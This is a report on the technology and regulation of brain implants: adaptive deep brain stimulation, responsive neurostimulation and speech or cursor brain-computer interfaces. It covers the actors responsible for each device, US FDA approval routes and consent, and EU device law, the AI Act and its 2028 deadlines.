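# Rules and Responsibility for Brain Implants That Use Machine Learning

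## Brain implants, the machine learning in them and the people responsible for them

A brain implant is a device that a surgeon places in or on the brain, or inside one of its blood vessels, to record neural activity, stimulate the brain, or both. Deep brain stimulation (DBS), the most widely used kind, treats Parkinson's disease and several other disorders by passing current through electrodes deep in the brain. Responsive neurostimulation detects abnormal activity in people with epilepsy and delivers electrical pulses to interrupt it. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records neural activity, usually in a person with paralysis, and turns it into cursor movements, text or speech.

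Many brain implants now run software that acts on brain signals without anyone approving each action. Some of this software uses machine learning, meaning that its parameters come from fitting a model to example data, but much of it does not. For example, a stimulator follows a fixed rule if it raises its current whenever a measurement passes a threshold that a neurologist entered. Anyone with the programming tablet can read and change that threshold. A neural network that picks words for a paralysed user has no such threshold to inspect. This difference affects who could have foreseen or corrected a failure.

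Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026) argue in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* that these technologies all follow the same sequence, from sensing through decoding or control to stimulation or some other output. This is a fair description of the hardware, but the decoding or control step varies a great deal from device to device.

### Deep brain stimulation

In conventional DBS, the surgeon places a thin lead in the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus internus, two small structures in the brain's movement circuits, and connects it under the skin to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. The generator sends pulses continuously, whatever the patient is doing. A clinician chooses which contacts on the lead carry current and sets the amplitude, width and frequency of the pulses. The device takes no measurements and does not adjust the pulses itself, so the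 treatment depends on the placement of the lead and on those settings.

Adaptive stimulation adds a feedback loop, in which the lead that stimulates the brain also records the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of nearby neurons. According to *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026), most devices for Parkinson's disease use a Fourier transform on the implant to split this signal into frequencies, then track the power of a single peak in the beta band, between 13 and 30 hertz. High beta power tends to accompany slowness and stiffness, and it falls when medication or stimulation takes effect.

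A controller compares that one number with thresholds. With a single threshold, stimulation goes up when beta power crosses the line and comes down when it drops back, fast enough to cut short bursts lasting more than half a second. With two thresholds the rule is slower. Write *b* for beta power, *L* and *U* for the lower and upper thresholds, and *A* for the stimulation current:

- if *b* > *U*, raise *A* towards its upper limit;
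- if *b* < *L*, lower *A* towards its lower limit;
- otherwise, leave *A* where it is.

The current changes over minutes as medication levels rise and fall through the day. This works like a thermostat with two set points, and neither version uses machine learning. Experimental variants can be just as simple. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a system for people whose gait freezes that responds to how long beta bursts last, again using a single threshold.

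The clinician chooses nearly all the numerical settings. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) programmed eight patients on Medtronic's commercial dual-threshold system. They first picked a contact and a beta peak, and the implant then logged beta power for several days while the patient was at home. Following the manufacturer's guidance, the clinicians set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the daytime readings. They also chose the upper and lower limits for the current. Although the percentiles come from the patient's own data, the implant does not learn from them. It applies the values a person enters until someone changes them.

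The first settings were often wrong. At the first follow-up visit, stimulation was stuck at one of its limits in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres. Patients needed an average of 7.8 programming visits before the settings were satisfactory or they went back to continuous stimulation, and six of the eight stayed on the adaptive mode. In one patient, walking produced electrical artefacts that the implant registered as beta power, so the current climbed during walks and fell at rest. Extra current can cause dyskinesia (involuntary movement), which creates more artefact. The clinicians used the cleaner recording to control stimulation on both sides of the brain, lowered the upper current limit, and made the device wait 3.6 seconds before responding to a high reading. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, a methods paper from the main trial of the technology,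 gives a programmable range of only 1.2 to 2 seconds for that delay. The built-in protections, as Koeglsperger and colleagues describe them, are smoothing, short lockout periods and limits on amplitude, and they do not deal adequately with movement.

That trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people who already had conventional DBS. Adaptive stimulation gave them on average about 1.4 more hours a day of good movement without troublesome dyskinesia, though results varied widely. Compared with continuous stimulation, the dual-threshold mode did better for 22 participants and worse for 13, and the single-threshold mode did better for 13 and worse for 16. About 45% preferred an adaptive mode even though their diaries showed fewer good hours. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that these patients may have valued steadiness or a sense of control that a diary does not capture. The brain signal, the diary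 and the patient's own judgment can support different conclusions about whether the device is working, and someone has to decide which to rely on.

### Responsive neurostimulation

The RNS System, made by the American company NeuroPace, provided closed-loop stimulation for epilepsy years before adaptive DBS reached the market. Its stimulator is set into the skull and connects to leads on or in the brain near where seizures begin. Lampert, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, report that the system has eight contacts, four sensing channels and a battery that lasts about eleven years.

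The implant records continuously and computes simple features of the signal. One is line length, the sum of the absolute differences between successive samples, Σ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ₋₁|. Line length grows when the signal's amplitude or frequency increases, as often happens when a seizure starts. If the recent value differs enough from the longer-term trend, the device delivers a short burst of pulses. Engineers wrote the formula, but a neurologist chooses the features, thresholds and pulse strength, then reviews stored recordings and adjusts the settings over months. Researchers have trained classifiers to help neurologists sort those recordings, but the classifiers do not decide when the implant delivers pulses.

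### Recording brain-computer interfaces

Among brain implants, machine learning is used mainly in brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). Their electrodes differ widely. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, uses a robot to insert flexible threads into the cortex. Synchron's Stentrode sits in a blood vessel, and Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7 is a thin film on the brain's surface. Fixed signal processing filters the recording and reduces it to features, such as how often neurons near each electrode fire in a short window.

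A decoder then turns those features into an output. To train it, the user attempts movements or sentences that appear on a screen, so that the software has recordings paired with known targets, and an algorithm adjusts the decoder's parameters until its outputs match. For a cursor, the target is a direction and a click. Speech is harder, because the decoder must work out where each sound starts as well as which sound it is. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, describe systems that often pair the neural decoder with a second learned component, a language model, which favours likely sequences of words. A common way to combine the two is to score each candidate sentence *W* for a recording *x*:

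score(*W*) = log P(*W* | *x*) + λ log P(*W*)

The neural decoder supplies the first term and the language model the second. An engineer usually chooses the weight λ. If it is high, the output reads smoothly even where the neural evidence is weak, and the user may "say" a sentence that they did not intend. The decoder depends on recordings from the user, while the language model is trained on text that other people wrote and often comes from another supplier.

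The results can be very good. In their review, Mavrych and colleagues cite one participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. This participant's implant was in use for more than eight months and reached 97.5% word accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Another participant reached a median of 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. These figures come from single participants or very small groups, and Mavrych and colleagues treat them as proof of concept.

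Unlike thresholds on a tablet, decoders also become less accurate over time. Electrodes shift, tissue grows around them, hardware ages and brain activity varies, so the signals the decoder receives stop matching the patterns it learned. Users also change how they attempt a word after seeing what the system produced. Somebody has to notice the decline and retrain the model, and each retraining changes the software in a device already in use.

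### What is approved and what is still in trials

Conventional DBS is an established treatment. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for Parkinson's disease, essential tremor and epilepsy. The agency also allows DBS for dystonia and treatment-resistant obsessive-compulsive disorder under a humanitarian exemption, which covers conditions that affect few people. DBS for depression, chronic pain and Alzheimer's disease is still at the research stage.

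On 24 February 2025, Medtronic (2025) announced FDA approval of its adaptive system for Parkinson's disease and called it the largest commercial launch of BCI technology ever. The product is a threshold controller for a stimulator and produces no commands, text or speech, so it is not a BCI as this report uses the term. Newronika (2026), a company in Milan, announced on 14 July 2026 that its adaptive system had received the CE mark, which permits sale in Europe.

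The FDA approved the RNS System in 2013. NeuroPace sells it for adults whose seizures start in a particular part of the brain. In *NeuroPace Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*, Jones (2026) reported in August that the company was still in talks with the FDA about extending its use to a generalised form of epilepsy.

No BCI has FDA approval for long-term use, though Neuralink is the furthest along. On 25 November 2026 it announced FDA permission to begin LINK, which it described as the first US pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. Companies use the results of a pivotal trial to support their application to sell a device. Neuralink reported "30+ participants" across its work to date and said that people with ALS may be eligible. Silverman pointed out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink did not give the size or length of the trial, and that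 the permission covers the study, not sale of the implant. Neuralink also has an early feasibility study at hospitals in London and Newcastle.

Paradromics, a company in Austin, Texas, is at an earlier stage. The FDA gave permission for its feasibility study, Connect-One, in November 2025, and surgeons at University of Michigan Health completed the first long-term implantation in June 2026. Paradromics reported that by October the participant was using the implant to speak through a synthesised voice, send messages and make phone calls.

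In December 2025, Lampert and colleagues also listed Synchron's Stentrode as investigational. If Neuralink's description of LINK is right, Synchron had not begun a US pivotal trial by late November 2026. In 2025, the FDA cleared Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7 array, but only for implantation for up to 30 days. This allows temporary use around a hospital procedure, but not permanent use as an aid for someone who cannot speak.

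### Who controls the implant, and who can see what it does

Eleven kinds of actor are involved with an implant over its life. The table shows their usual responsibilities, which contracts and study protocols can change.

| Actor | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Hardware, available signal features, control rules, permitted ranges, updates | Design and test records, complaints, and any patient data that the system uploads |
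| Software supplier | Its own component, such as a language model or a phone's operating system | Faults in that component; seldom the patient's condition |
| Surgeon | Target, placement, later repair or removal | Scans, the operation, surgical complications |
| Programming clinician | Contacts, thresholds, current limits, follow-up | Tablet readings, device logs, the patient in clinic |
| Company field representative | Technical advice in the operating room and clinic, but no prescribing | The clinician's screen, and similar problems at other hospitals |
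| Hospital | Staff, purchasing, clinic time, networks | Medical records and complications that it treats |
| Research sponsor | Protocol, funding, the end of the study | Study data and adverse events from every site |
| Ethics board | Whether a study may start or continue, and the consent form | The protocol and what investigators send |
| Regulator | Permission for trials and sale, changes to either, enforcement | Applications, inspections and reports |
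| Insurer | Payment for surgery, visits and replacement parts | Claims and requests for cover |
| Patient | Consent, charging, daily use, and any adjustments that the clinician allows | Symptoms and outputs; little of the signal behind them |

One organisation can appear in several rows. Paradromics makes its implant and also sponsors the trial, so it controls the decoder, the study and much of the information about both. At University College London Hospitals, by contrast, a research unit manages the British Neuralink study, and a joint office of the hospital and the university helped set it up, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*.

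The people who choose an implant's settings often do not see what it does as it happens. In the case of the walking patient, Medtronic had chosen the signal feature and the safeguards, and the clinicians had chosen the thresholds, but only the patient was present when the current rose. The log the clinicians could later review held ten-minute averages of beta power, which do not by themselves distinguish worsening disease from walking. The clinicians confirmed the cause by streaming the signal live while the patient walked in the clinic. They also had less freedom than one might assume from the settings on the tablet. Busch and colleagues note that the commercial system restricted their choice of signals and control rules, and in two of the eight patients the contacts that could sense were not the ones that treated symptoms best.

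The gap is wider with a speech BCI, because the user sees the words but not how much the language model contributed to them. A clinician may be able to tell that accuracy has fallen but unable to repair the decoder.

The number of people and companies involved is also growing. In August 2026 the FDA let Paradromics' study participants connect their own laptops, tablets and phones to the implant without separate sign-off for each device, according to *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* (Shryock, 2026). This helps people who want to use an ordinary phone, but it also means that a phone maker's routine update could interrupt someone's speech. In October the agency dropped the requirement that participants live within a four-hour drive of a study hospital. Participants who get primary care elsewhere must now be willing to give that clinician's contact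 details, and Paradromics was still working out with investigators and ethics boards how to support people who travel far. A local doctor may therefore be the first to see a problem with an implant but have no means of adjusting it.

In that arrangement, many people each hold part of a duty, and it is hard to establish which part. Other duties may belong to nobody. Foulkes and colleagues found that sponsors of implant trials typically have no long-term plan for devices meant to stay in the brain for life, and insurers frequently refuse to pay for maintaining an investigational device. Dividing duties more clearly would help a patient whose clinician and manufacturer each expect the other to catch a fault, but not one whose sponsor has closed the study and left no successor. For each thing an implant requires, from guarding its recordings to replacing its battery, has the law given the duty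 to no one, or divided it among people who each see only part of the problem?

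## What United States law requires before an implant reaches patients

Before a company can sell an implant in the United States, the law requires it to produce evidence for the device, and the FDA decides whether that evidence is good enough. Congress set up this system in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices into three classes by risk.

Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, are the simplest and mostly need only to follow general manufacturing rules. For class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, the FDA can add standards specific to the type of device. Class III devices carry the highest risk and normally need premarket approval (PMA). The FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* lists deep brain stimulators in class III, but neurostimulators as a broader group in class II.

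Wilkins, Coffin and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the gap*, expect that implanted BCIs will always be in class III because of the surgery, the risk of cyberattack and possible long-term changes to the brain or personality. Other implants vary more in class. Saver and Saver (2026), in *Neural Implants*, cite a review of an international database in which 57% of neural implants were class II and 40% were class III. The database collects recalls and safety alerts, so the proportions among all implants on sale may differ.

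A company may need one kind of permission to test an implant and another to sell it:

| Permission | What it allows | What the company must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigational device exemption (IDE) | Testing an unapproved device in people | The potential benefits justify the risks, and the study keeps the remaining risks as low as is appropriate | Neuralink's and Paradromics' trials |
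| PMA | Sale of a high-risk device | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | NeuroPace's RNS System |
| 510(k) clearance | Sale of a device similar to one already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that earlier device | Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7 |
| Humanitarian device exemption | Sale for a condition that affects no more than 8,000 patients in the country | Safety and probable benefit, without the proof of effectiveness that a PMA needs | DBS for dystonia |

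### Testing an implant in people

The full IDE rules apply to devices that pose a "significant risk". The sponsor first judges whether its device does and presents that judgment to an ethics board, but the FDA stated in May 2021 guidance that it generally considers implanted BCIs to be significant-risk devices.

That guidance covers BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation, and it is the FDA's fullest statement of the evidence it wants for these devices. It does not bind the FDA or companies, and a company can propose another way to meet the law. The agency describes the guidance as initial thinking about a technology still at an early stage.

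The evidence begins with laboratory and animal tests. The FDA recommends that companies inspect devices removed from animals for corrosion and damaged insulation, and that they compare the electrical stimulation used in animals with the stimulation planned for people. If the human study may involve removing the implant, the FDA recommends that the animal study include removal too.

Human testing often starts with an early feasibility study, which gives a first indication of whether the device is safe and works. The FDA recommends one when laboratory and animal tests cannot provide enough information for the developer to finish the design. Researchers may use unvalidated outcome measures, since part of the study's purpose is to find out what to measure. Paradromics' Connect-One is an early feasibility study.

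Before a pivotal trial begins, the sponsor must state its hypotheses, choose the outcomes that will count as success or failure, and identify the smallest improvement that would matter to a patient. For a speech BCI, for instance, the sponsor might have to decide how many correct words a minute would make a real difference to someone who cannot talk.

The FDA recommends following participants for at least a year, because implanted electrodes can lose their ability to pick up signals and animal studies may not predict how long the electrodes will last in people. It also wants companies to test BCIs in participants' homes. A system that works well with an engineer present may be too demanding for a relative who has to start it every morning, so the agency asks companies to assess whether caregivers have the time, attention and physical ability to help.

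The FDA advises sponsors to consider requiring that trial participants can communicate by speech or typing, and to consider excluding anyone who relies on a ventilator. These criteria could exclude people with advanced ALS, who may be unable to speak or type and may need a ventilator, but who are among those with the most to gain from a speech BCI. A sponsor can depart from the criteria if it gives a clinical reason. If it follows them, the trial will provide little evidence about some of the people most likely to want the device.

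FDA oversight continues after a study starts. Paradromics could drop its limit on travel distance only after the agency approved a protocol amendment.

This process takes years. In *On the Reg*, a newsletter on neurotechnology regulation, Rao (2026) includes an estimate from Max Hodak, who runs the neurotechnology company Science Corp. Hodak allowed about a year to prepare a trial, more time to enrol and implant the participants, and two years of follow-up before the main application. He expected FDA review to take roughly another year, while three-year results were still coming in. This is one founder's forecast for an unusual device that combines living cells with electronics, but the sequence is much the same for other permanent implants.

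### Ethics boards and consent

A trial also needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the American term for a research ethics board. Its members must include physicians, scientists and nonscientists. The board can reject a study or demand changes, and must review an approved study at least once a year while it runs.

The FDA and the board both weigh risks against benefits, but the board pays particular attention to participants' rights and to what the researchers tell them. This attention matters most in a feasibility study, where participants undergo brain surgery with no promise of benefit. Wilkins and colleagues accept that knowledge useful to future patients can help justify such a study. The board has to make sure participants understand that they may not benefit and that the study is partly meant to help future patients.

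Many institutional review boards have little practice at judging studies of implanted brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). Saver and Saver report that researchers registered only 23 trials of neural implants in the United States from 2017 to 2024. As a result, according to Wilkins and colleagues, boards often have to learn about implanted BCIs from scratch for each study. Few neurologists or neurosurgeons have the experience to advise them, and most boards have no cybersecurity expert. A board without one may treat hacking as a privacy problem and overlook that an attacker could make the device do something the user did not intend.

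Federal research rules require researchers seeking consent to explain that the device is experimental, what the study is for, and which risks or discomforts are reasonably foreseeable. They must also give people enough time to consider the study and minimise pressure on them. If an adult cannot consent, a legally authorised representative may be able to do so, but the review board must first decide whether the study should include such people.

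Paralysis further complicates consent because a volunteer can be fully capable of deciding but unable to express the decision without help. If a caregiver interprets, the researchers may not know whether an answer reflects the volunteer's wish or the caregiver's. They can check by asking the same question in several ways or by relying on yes-or-no answers. The volunteer may also want to join mainly to make life easier for the caregiver, and questioning cannot settle whether that choice is free.

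People may forget even a careful conversation. Saver and Saver describe research in which about a third of implant participants could not remember discussing post-study access to the device only days or weeks earlier. The proportion was about the same six months later. These participants may have understood the terms at the time, but people who have forgotten the terms cannot plan for the end of the study. Saver and Saver recommend several conversations on specific subjects instead of a single form.

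Once the FDA has approved an implant, these research rules no longer govern its ordinary use, and consent becomes a matter of state law. Doctors must disclose the important foreseeable risks and the reasonable alternatives. Some states judge disclosure by what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others by what a prudent doctor would say. Both tests are hard to apply to software. Law360's *Brain Computer Interfaces Boot Up Multipronged Legal Issues* raises the question of how a patient can consent to an AI feature that does not yet exist at the time of surgery.

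### The routes to sale

For a PMA, the company must give "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. Under FDA regulations, safety means the probable health benefits outweigh the probable risks when people use the device as intended. Effectiveness means the device produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. A device can therefore pass even if it has serious side effects or fails to help many of the people who receive it. The company usually relies on one or more clinical trials to show that the device meets these standards.

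NeuroPace spent sixteen years and more than $315 million bringing its epilepsy implant, the RNS System, to approval, according to Saver and Saver. The device was a new kind of permanent implant, so NeuroPace could not rely on another company's evidence. Synchron faces a similar task with its BCI. Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reports that a $200 million funding round will pay for the pivotal trial, which Synchron must complete before applying for a PMA.

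Medtronic had a much easier path to approval for adaptive stimulation in 2025. The FDA had first allowed DBS for Parkinson's disease and essential tremor in 1997, so surgeons and regulators already had decades of experience with the leads and the operation. Only the new way of controlling the current needed testing. Because everyone in the main trial already had conventional DBS, the researchers could compare adaptive and conventional stimulation in the same person. A company that changes a device sold under a PMA normally applies for a supplement to the existing approval, and the review concentrates on the change.

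Precision Neuroscience avoided a PMA by obtaining 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to compare its device with a "predicate", an earlier device that is already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, the company must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA can ask for clinical data but often does not.

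Electrodes on the surface of the brain are an established way to find where seizures start, so Precision had to show only that Layer 7 is comparable to existing electrodes for temporary use. It did not have to show that Layer 7 would work as a long-term BCI. Using surface electrodes to move a computer cursor is still investigational, according to Saver and Saver's list of neural devices.

The weakness of the 510(k) route is that small differences can add up. The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device, which may have been compared with a still older one. A company can then sell an implant several generations removed from any device tested in a clinical trial. Each comparison may have been reasonable, but the FDA may never have seen trial evidence for the combined changes.

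The FDA can speed up either a PMA or a 510(k) review through its Breakthrough Devices Program. To qualify, a device must offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. It must also use a breakthrough technology, have no approved alternative, offer significant advantages over existing options, or be a device whose availability is in patients' best interests. Neuralink has received breakthrough designation for more than one use of its implant, including speech in 2025.

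A breakthrough device still needs reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, or substantial equivalence under the 510(k) route. But FDA guidance allows "a greater extent of uncertainty" about benefits and risks where earlier access would probably help patients and adequate controls will apply after sale. There is a good case for accepting some uncertainty, since waiting three years for better data could mean that someone with ALS never uses the device. However, the patient bears the extra risk, and this approach relies on post-approval studies and injury reports that do not exist when the FDA decides.

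This approach may be spreading. Rao quotes Nada Hanafi, a consultant to device companies, who has found the agency increasingly willing to approve innovative devices after one or two years of follow-up and then monitor them closely. This is one consultant's impression, and Hanafi gave no figures for how often it happens.

### Guidance on AI, and the people who apply it

In its 2021 BCI guidance, the FDA asks companies to describe their algorithms, preferably with flow charts of the inputs and outputs. A flow chart can explain a threshold rule almost completely, but it leaves out most of what determines which words a neural network produces. The agency has since added that implanted BCIs should generally come with its "Enhanced" level of software documentation. Law360 complains more broadly that the FDA developed its rules for implants largely with pacemakers and orthopaedic hardware in mind.

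As of early October 2026, the FDA had not finished its more general guidance on AI-enabled devices. The agency published a 67-page draft in January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the draft recommends companies manage risks, data and the user interface throughout a product's life. The FDA then put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it moved to the top list for fiscal 2027. The draft gives companies a good idea of what reviewers may ask for, but the agency can still change it.

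The FDA has finalized one related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers software changes that the agency approves in advance.

The FDA's policy on generative AI is at a much earlier stage. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to assess devices that use generative AI, both before and after they go on sale. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the paper covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, and it is neither draft nor final guidance. A speech BCI might well fit that description if a language model helps compose the user's sentences. The FDA plans to draft guidance during fiscal 2027, so companies may have to design their pivotal trials before they know what the FDA will recommend.

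The agency is doing this work while losing senior staff. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned on 12 May 2026. Rao reported another wave of departures afterwards, including veteran leaders and the FDA's first head of AI, who had been in the job for only months. Specialists in neurotechnology regulation had also been leaving for industry. But Rao credited Michelle Tarver with steady leadership of the centre that reviews devices.

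It is unclear whether any of this has affected the review of brain implants. Rao gives no figures on review times. The FDA was still approving BCI trials and changes to them in November, so reviews had not stopped. Determining whether they have become slower or less thorough would require comparing similar applications from before and after the departures.

### What the test leaves out

The most obvious omission is long-term evidence. A trial might follow people for one or two years, but a patient may live with an implant for decades. Patients can usually stop taking a drug that turns out to have a late side effect. Removing an implant requires more surgery, which can be riskier than the original operation if tissue has grown around the device, so some people will have to keep an implant that no longer helps them.

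Changes in personality or sense of self are harder to assess. Saver and Saver argue that the FDA has traditionally concentrated on medical complications such as bleeding, infection and damage to brain tissue. This criticism is fair, although the FDA's BCI guidance does ask sponsors to record all adverse events and suggest enrolling people whose caregivers can watch for behavioural changes every day.

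The larger problem is deciding how to value such a change. Some people with DBS feel that it gives them back control of their lives, while others feel less in control or less like themselves. A relative might report a change as a problem when the patient welcomes it. The FDA can count how often these effects occur, but the standard that "probable benefits outweigh probable risks" provides no obvious way to weigh them for people who want different things.

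The FDA assesses an implant for the medical use that the company proposes, but the implant might also enhance a patient's abilities. A device meant to restore memory after a stroke might, in principle, improve memory beyond the normal range. The usual review would not consider whether only rich people could afford such enhancement, or whether others would feel pressure to have the surgery. Saver and Saver cite a Pew survey in which 56% of respondents thought that using brain chips to process information would be bad for society, and 83% wanted a higher testing standard than for other medical devices. The survey was about chips that improve cognitive function, so it is weak evidence of what people think about a speech implant for someone with paralysis.

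This gap matters little at present. Saver and Saver regard cognitive enhancement as the most distant of the proposed uses, since nobody knows how to produce it reliably. But an implant can acquire new uses once it is in place. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a stroke patient who received an implant from Cortec to support recovery of movement and later used the same hardware to control a computer. Both uses were still for someone with a disability.

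Saver and Saver's main proposal for the approval process is to require a short feasibility study, with few participants, before a company begins a larger trial to support premarket approval. The law does not expressly require such a study now. They point to BROADEN, a trial of deep brain stimulation for depression that failed to produce promising results after many people had already received implants. Critics asked whether more feasibility work could have prevented this. A small study first would let a company change the design while few people had the old version, and before it had invested so much that changing course became difficult.

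The proposal is sensible, but it would probably make little difference to BCIs. Neuralink and Paradromics both began with feasibility studies, and the FDA already recommends them for devices still in development. A legal requirement would matter more for a company that wanted to move an established stimulator straight into a large trial for a new condition. It would not apply to devices that go through the 510(k) route. A short study would also miss harms that take years to appear.

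## What European, British and Chinese rules require

In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess medical devices, rather than a central regulator like the FDA. National authorities designate these bodies, and a manufacturer applies to one and pays it for the assessment. If the assessment is successful, the notified body issues a certificate. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the Union, as Newronika can now do with its adaptive stimulator.

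### How European device law treats implants

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, puts every active implantable device in class III, the highest of its four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). A device is active if it runs on a source of energy other than the body or gravity, so class III includes both battery-powered stimulators and recording BCIs. Software that drives a device takes the same class as the device, so a company cannot put a decoder in a lower class by moving it from the implant to a laptop.

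European classification is also stricter about temporary implants. A surgical device made for direct contact with the central nervous system is in class III even if it stays in the body for only a few days. Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7, which the FDA cleared by comparison with existing electrodes, would be in the same European class as a permanent implant.

The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning the procedures the company uses to design, build and monitor its devices. For a class III implant, it also assesses the technical file, which contains the design, risk analysis, laboratory tests, software validation and clinical evidence. The implant must perform as the manufacturer intends, and its risks must be acceptable given its benefits.

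The clinical evidence must normally include a trial in people, which needs permission from a national authority and an ethics committee. A company can avoid a trial if its implant is equivalent to one already on sale, but this exception is much narrower than the American 510(k) route. If another manufacturer makes the earlier implant, the company needs a contract that gives it full and continuing access to that implant's technical file, and few competitors would agree to this.

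For most new class III implants, the notified body must also submit its assessment of the clinical evidence to a panel of outside experts. The panel decides whether to give an opinion, and the notified body can depart from that opinion if it explains why. After the implant goes on sale, the notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year. The certificate lasts at most five years before it needs renewal.

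One objection to this system is that the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body that assesses its device. The law limits the problem by forbidding a company to apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. The FDA also charges fees, but a company that dislikes its questions cannot apply to another US regulator instead.

### When the AI Act applies as well

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI across many industries and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if it is a medical device in its own right or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside organization, called a notified body, to assess the device. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that most AI-enabled devices need this assessment and so become high-risk automatically. Device law requires the assessment for every active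 implant.

High-risk status under the EU AI Act does not change an implant's class under medical device law, according to *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), the consultancy OpenRegulatory's guide to the official questions and answers on how the two laws fit together.

The implant must also contain an AI system, which the Act defines as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A neural network that decodes speech clearly meets the definition. Medtronic's dual-threshold controller probably does not, because people set both its rule and its thresholds. *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race* (Platt, 2026) lists adaptive neuromodulation among the technologies that the high-risk rules cover. This is too broad, because it probably holds only for stimulators whose controllers have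 learned from data.

As a result, the AI Act may not apply to some adaptive stimulators already on sale. Device law still covers them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and narrowed its definition of "safety component", which affects software that forms only part of an implant. The term no longer includes AI used only for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A model that controls stimulation would clearly still count. A language model that tidies the wording of a speech BCI's output is a harder case. Its supplier could call it user assistance, but a wrong word might matter a great deal if the user is describing pain or refusing treatment. The manufacturer can avoid the question by treating the whole decoder, including the language model, as medical software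 in its own right.

### What the AI Act adds

The manufacturer, which the AI Act calls the provider, will have most of the new duties. It must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. Device law already requires this for physical harm, but the AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights. For a speech BCI, these might include loss of privacy or of control over what the device says in the user's name.

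The data used to train and test the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The manufacturer must also look for biases that could cause harm. The requirement for representative data is hard to apply to a neural decoder trained only on the person who will use it, since there is no wider group for the data to represent. It makes more sense for the language model, because a model trained mostly on standard written English might keep choosing the wrong words for someone who speaks a dialect.

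The system must also record events automatically so that people can later trace how a dangerous situation arose. The Act does not specify how detailed these logs must be, although their usefulness depends largely on their detail. The log in the walking patient's stimulator, for example, was too coarse to show what caused the problem.

Human oversight is the hardest of the EU AI Act's duties to apply to an implant. The manufacturer must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it is behaving oddly, and override or stop it. The deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to someone competent. But the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so a patient at home has no duty to supervise the implant. The hospital may have that duty, but it sees little of what the implant does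 between appointments, and it is unclear how far its responsibility extends once the patient has gone home.

The Act adds requirements on accuracy, cybersecurity, technical documentation, instructions and monitoring after sale. A manufacturer that buys a language model from another company must also have a written agreement setting out the information, technical access and help that the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Breaches of this rule are punishable by fines. Such an agreement could help a BCI company find out why a language model keeps changing a user's meaning. Without one, the company would depend on what the supplier chose to disclose.

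Manufacturers can build the AI duties into the quality system and technical file they already keep for device law, as Taylor Wessing advises, instead of creating a second set of paperwork. The notified body will check both sets of requirements in one assessment if it has staff who understand AI. Neither law covers compensation for injured patients, which comes mainly under the EU's Product Liability Directive and national law.

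### The delay to 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies to implants yet. The Digital Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), and took effect three days later. It delayed the duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device manufacturers, gives the old date as 2026, but that was the date for high-risk AI outside regulated products.

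The legislators delayed the duties because the technical standards, guidance and national authorities needed to apply them were not ready. The main dates for implants are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's first bans, including those on manipulation and on emotion recognition at work, took effect |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining AI duties with device law |
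| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection |
| Late January 2028 | Deadline for existing device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |

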